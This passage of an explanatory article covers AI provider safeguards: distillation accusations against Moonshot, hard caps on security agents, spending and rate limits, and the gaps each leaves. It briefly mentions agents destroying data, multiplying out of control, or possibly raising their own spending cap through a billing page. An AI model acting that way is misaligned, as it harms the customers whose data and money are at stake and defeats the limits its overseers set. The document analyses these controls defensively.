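In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had drawn on Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes Moonshot employee Randy Xia, who joked that copying Fable and training a new model within 15 days would be a world record. Xia counted from July 1, when Fable 5 returned after its suspension, but it had also been available for a few days in June. Still, two weeks is very little time to train a whole model, so it would be more plausible for Moonshot to have used Fable's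 answers in the final stages of training.

*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence for the claim about K3. The US agencies repeated the claim in September, but their advisory leaves some doubt about their care with details. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic didn't release that model until late September 2025.

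China's government rejects the accusations. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson for the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked evidence and reflected a double standard, because US companies had also trained on the output of Chinese models. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry repeated the argument in September and called distillation a neutral and common technique.

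Distillation is often legitimate, as Anthropic agrees, but that doesn't address the alleged use of fake accounts and stolen cards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors, and its figures come from its own records, so outsiders have little way to check the exact totals or which company was behind each account.

### Caps on what an agent can do

Companies also use caps to contain agents that make mistakes or run out of control. Praetorian's *AI Operational Guardrails* describes the limits in a security company's product, whose agents look for weaknesses in customers' systems. Program code enforces them:

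- A tool in the local agent's loop has 15 seconds to finish.
- Each tool can return at most 200 KB of data to the agent.
- An agent can perform only a set number of operations per session.
- Agents can start other agents, but only to a fixed depth.
- Scans have a rate limit, and a person must approve any active scan.

The depth limit is a constant in the program, so it is a hard limit for both users and agents. Without it, a small mistake could quickly create many agents. If every agent started three others, there would be 40 agents in total after three further generations and more than 88,000 after ten. The limits on operations and scans are configurable, so their strength depends on who can change the settings.

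The time and size limits mainly keep the product running smoothly. A 15-second timeout would not have prevented the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. If a customer record is 200 bytes, a 200 KB result can hold 1,000 records, and an agent can get more by calling the tool again. A limit on total data per session would be a better defence against theft, but even that wouldn't protect something as short as a password.

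Spending caps are useful against agents that get stuck in a loop. When an organisation reaches its monthly cap with Anthropic, its API requests fail until the next month unless it gets a higher limit. Customers can also set a lower cap. An agent with only an API key can't raise it, but an agent logged in to the billing page might be able to.

This kind of cap covers the cost of running the model, not money that the agent spends through its tools. A company that lets an agent issue refunds needs a separate cap on refunds, which should limit the total as well as each payment. With a limit of £50 per refund and no limit on the total, 1,000 refunds could cost £50,000.

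### Harms that need volume and harms that need one action

Caps work best when the harm grows with use. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, a company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps. They sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. Half as many messages would probably have done considerably less harm. The attack by Carlini and colleagues on OpenAI's babbage model also depended on volume. It took up to 4 million requests, and one account limited to 1,000 a day would have needed almost 11 years to send that many.

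A cap on attempts is much less useful when a single success does most of the damage. It can delay a jailbreak, but after the model has given out dangerous instructions, the attacker doesn't need to ask again. Even the first attempt to delete data may succeed, so the company has to withhold permission to delete, require approval or delay the deletion.

A spending cap has the same weakness. In one case Anthropic investigated, criminals used a stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A cap would have limited the owner's bill but not the damage from attacks that cost less than the cap.

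### The cost to heavy users

Rate limits mostly affect customers who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic may give new organisations lower limits than its standard ones until they build up a history, partly to prevent fraud. A company that launches a popular product can get errors because its use rises too fast. If it is on the Start tier and reaches its $500 monthly cap by the tenth, its product could stop working for about three weeks unless it gets a higher cap. The next tier allows only $1,000, and the one above that allows $200,000.

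Customers can request higher limits, negotiate custom ones, or reduce their use by storing repeated text. These options are harder for a small company that needs more capacity immediately.

Identity checks also exclude people who have only a digital or temporary paper ID, and some users object to handing over a passport. TechRadar reported worries that the company might keep the data or use it for other purposes, but Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm identity. Persona, which runs the checks, holds the ID and selfie.

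A provider can also mistake a legitimate customer for a copier. A company that sorts a million old documents may open a new account, use its full allowance immediately and send nearly identical prompts. The US agencies recommend subtly changing the answers sent to suspected copiers so that those answers are less useful for training. Exceeding a rate limit produces an error message, but a customer may never find out that the provider altered the answers.
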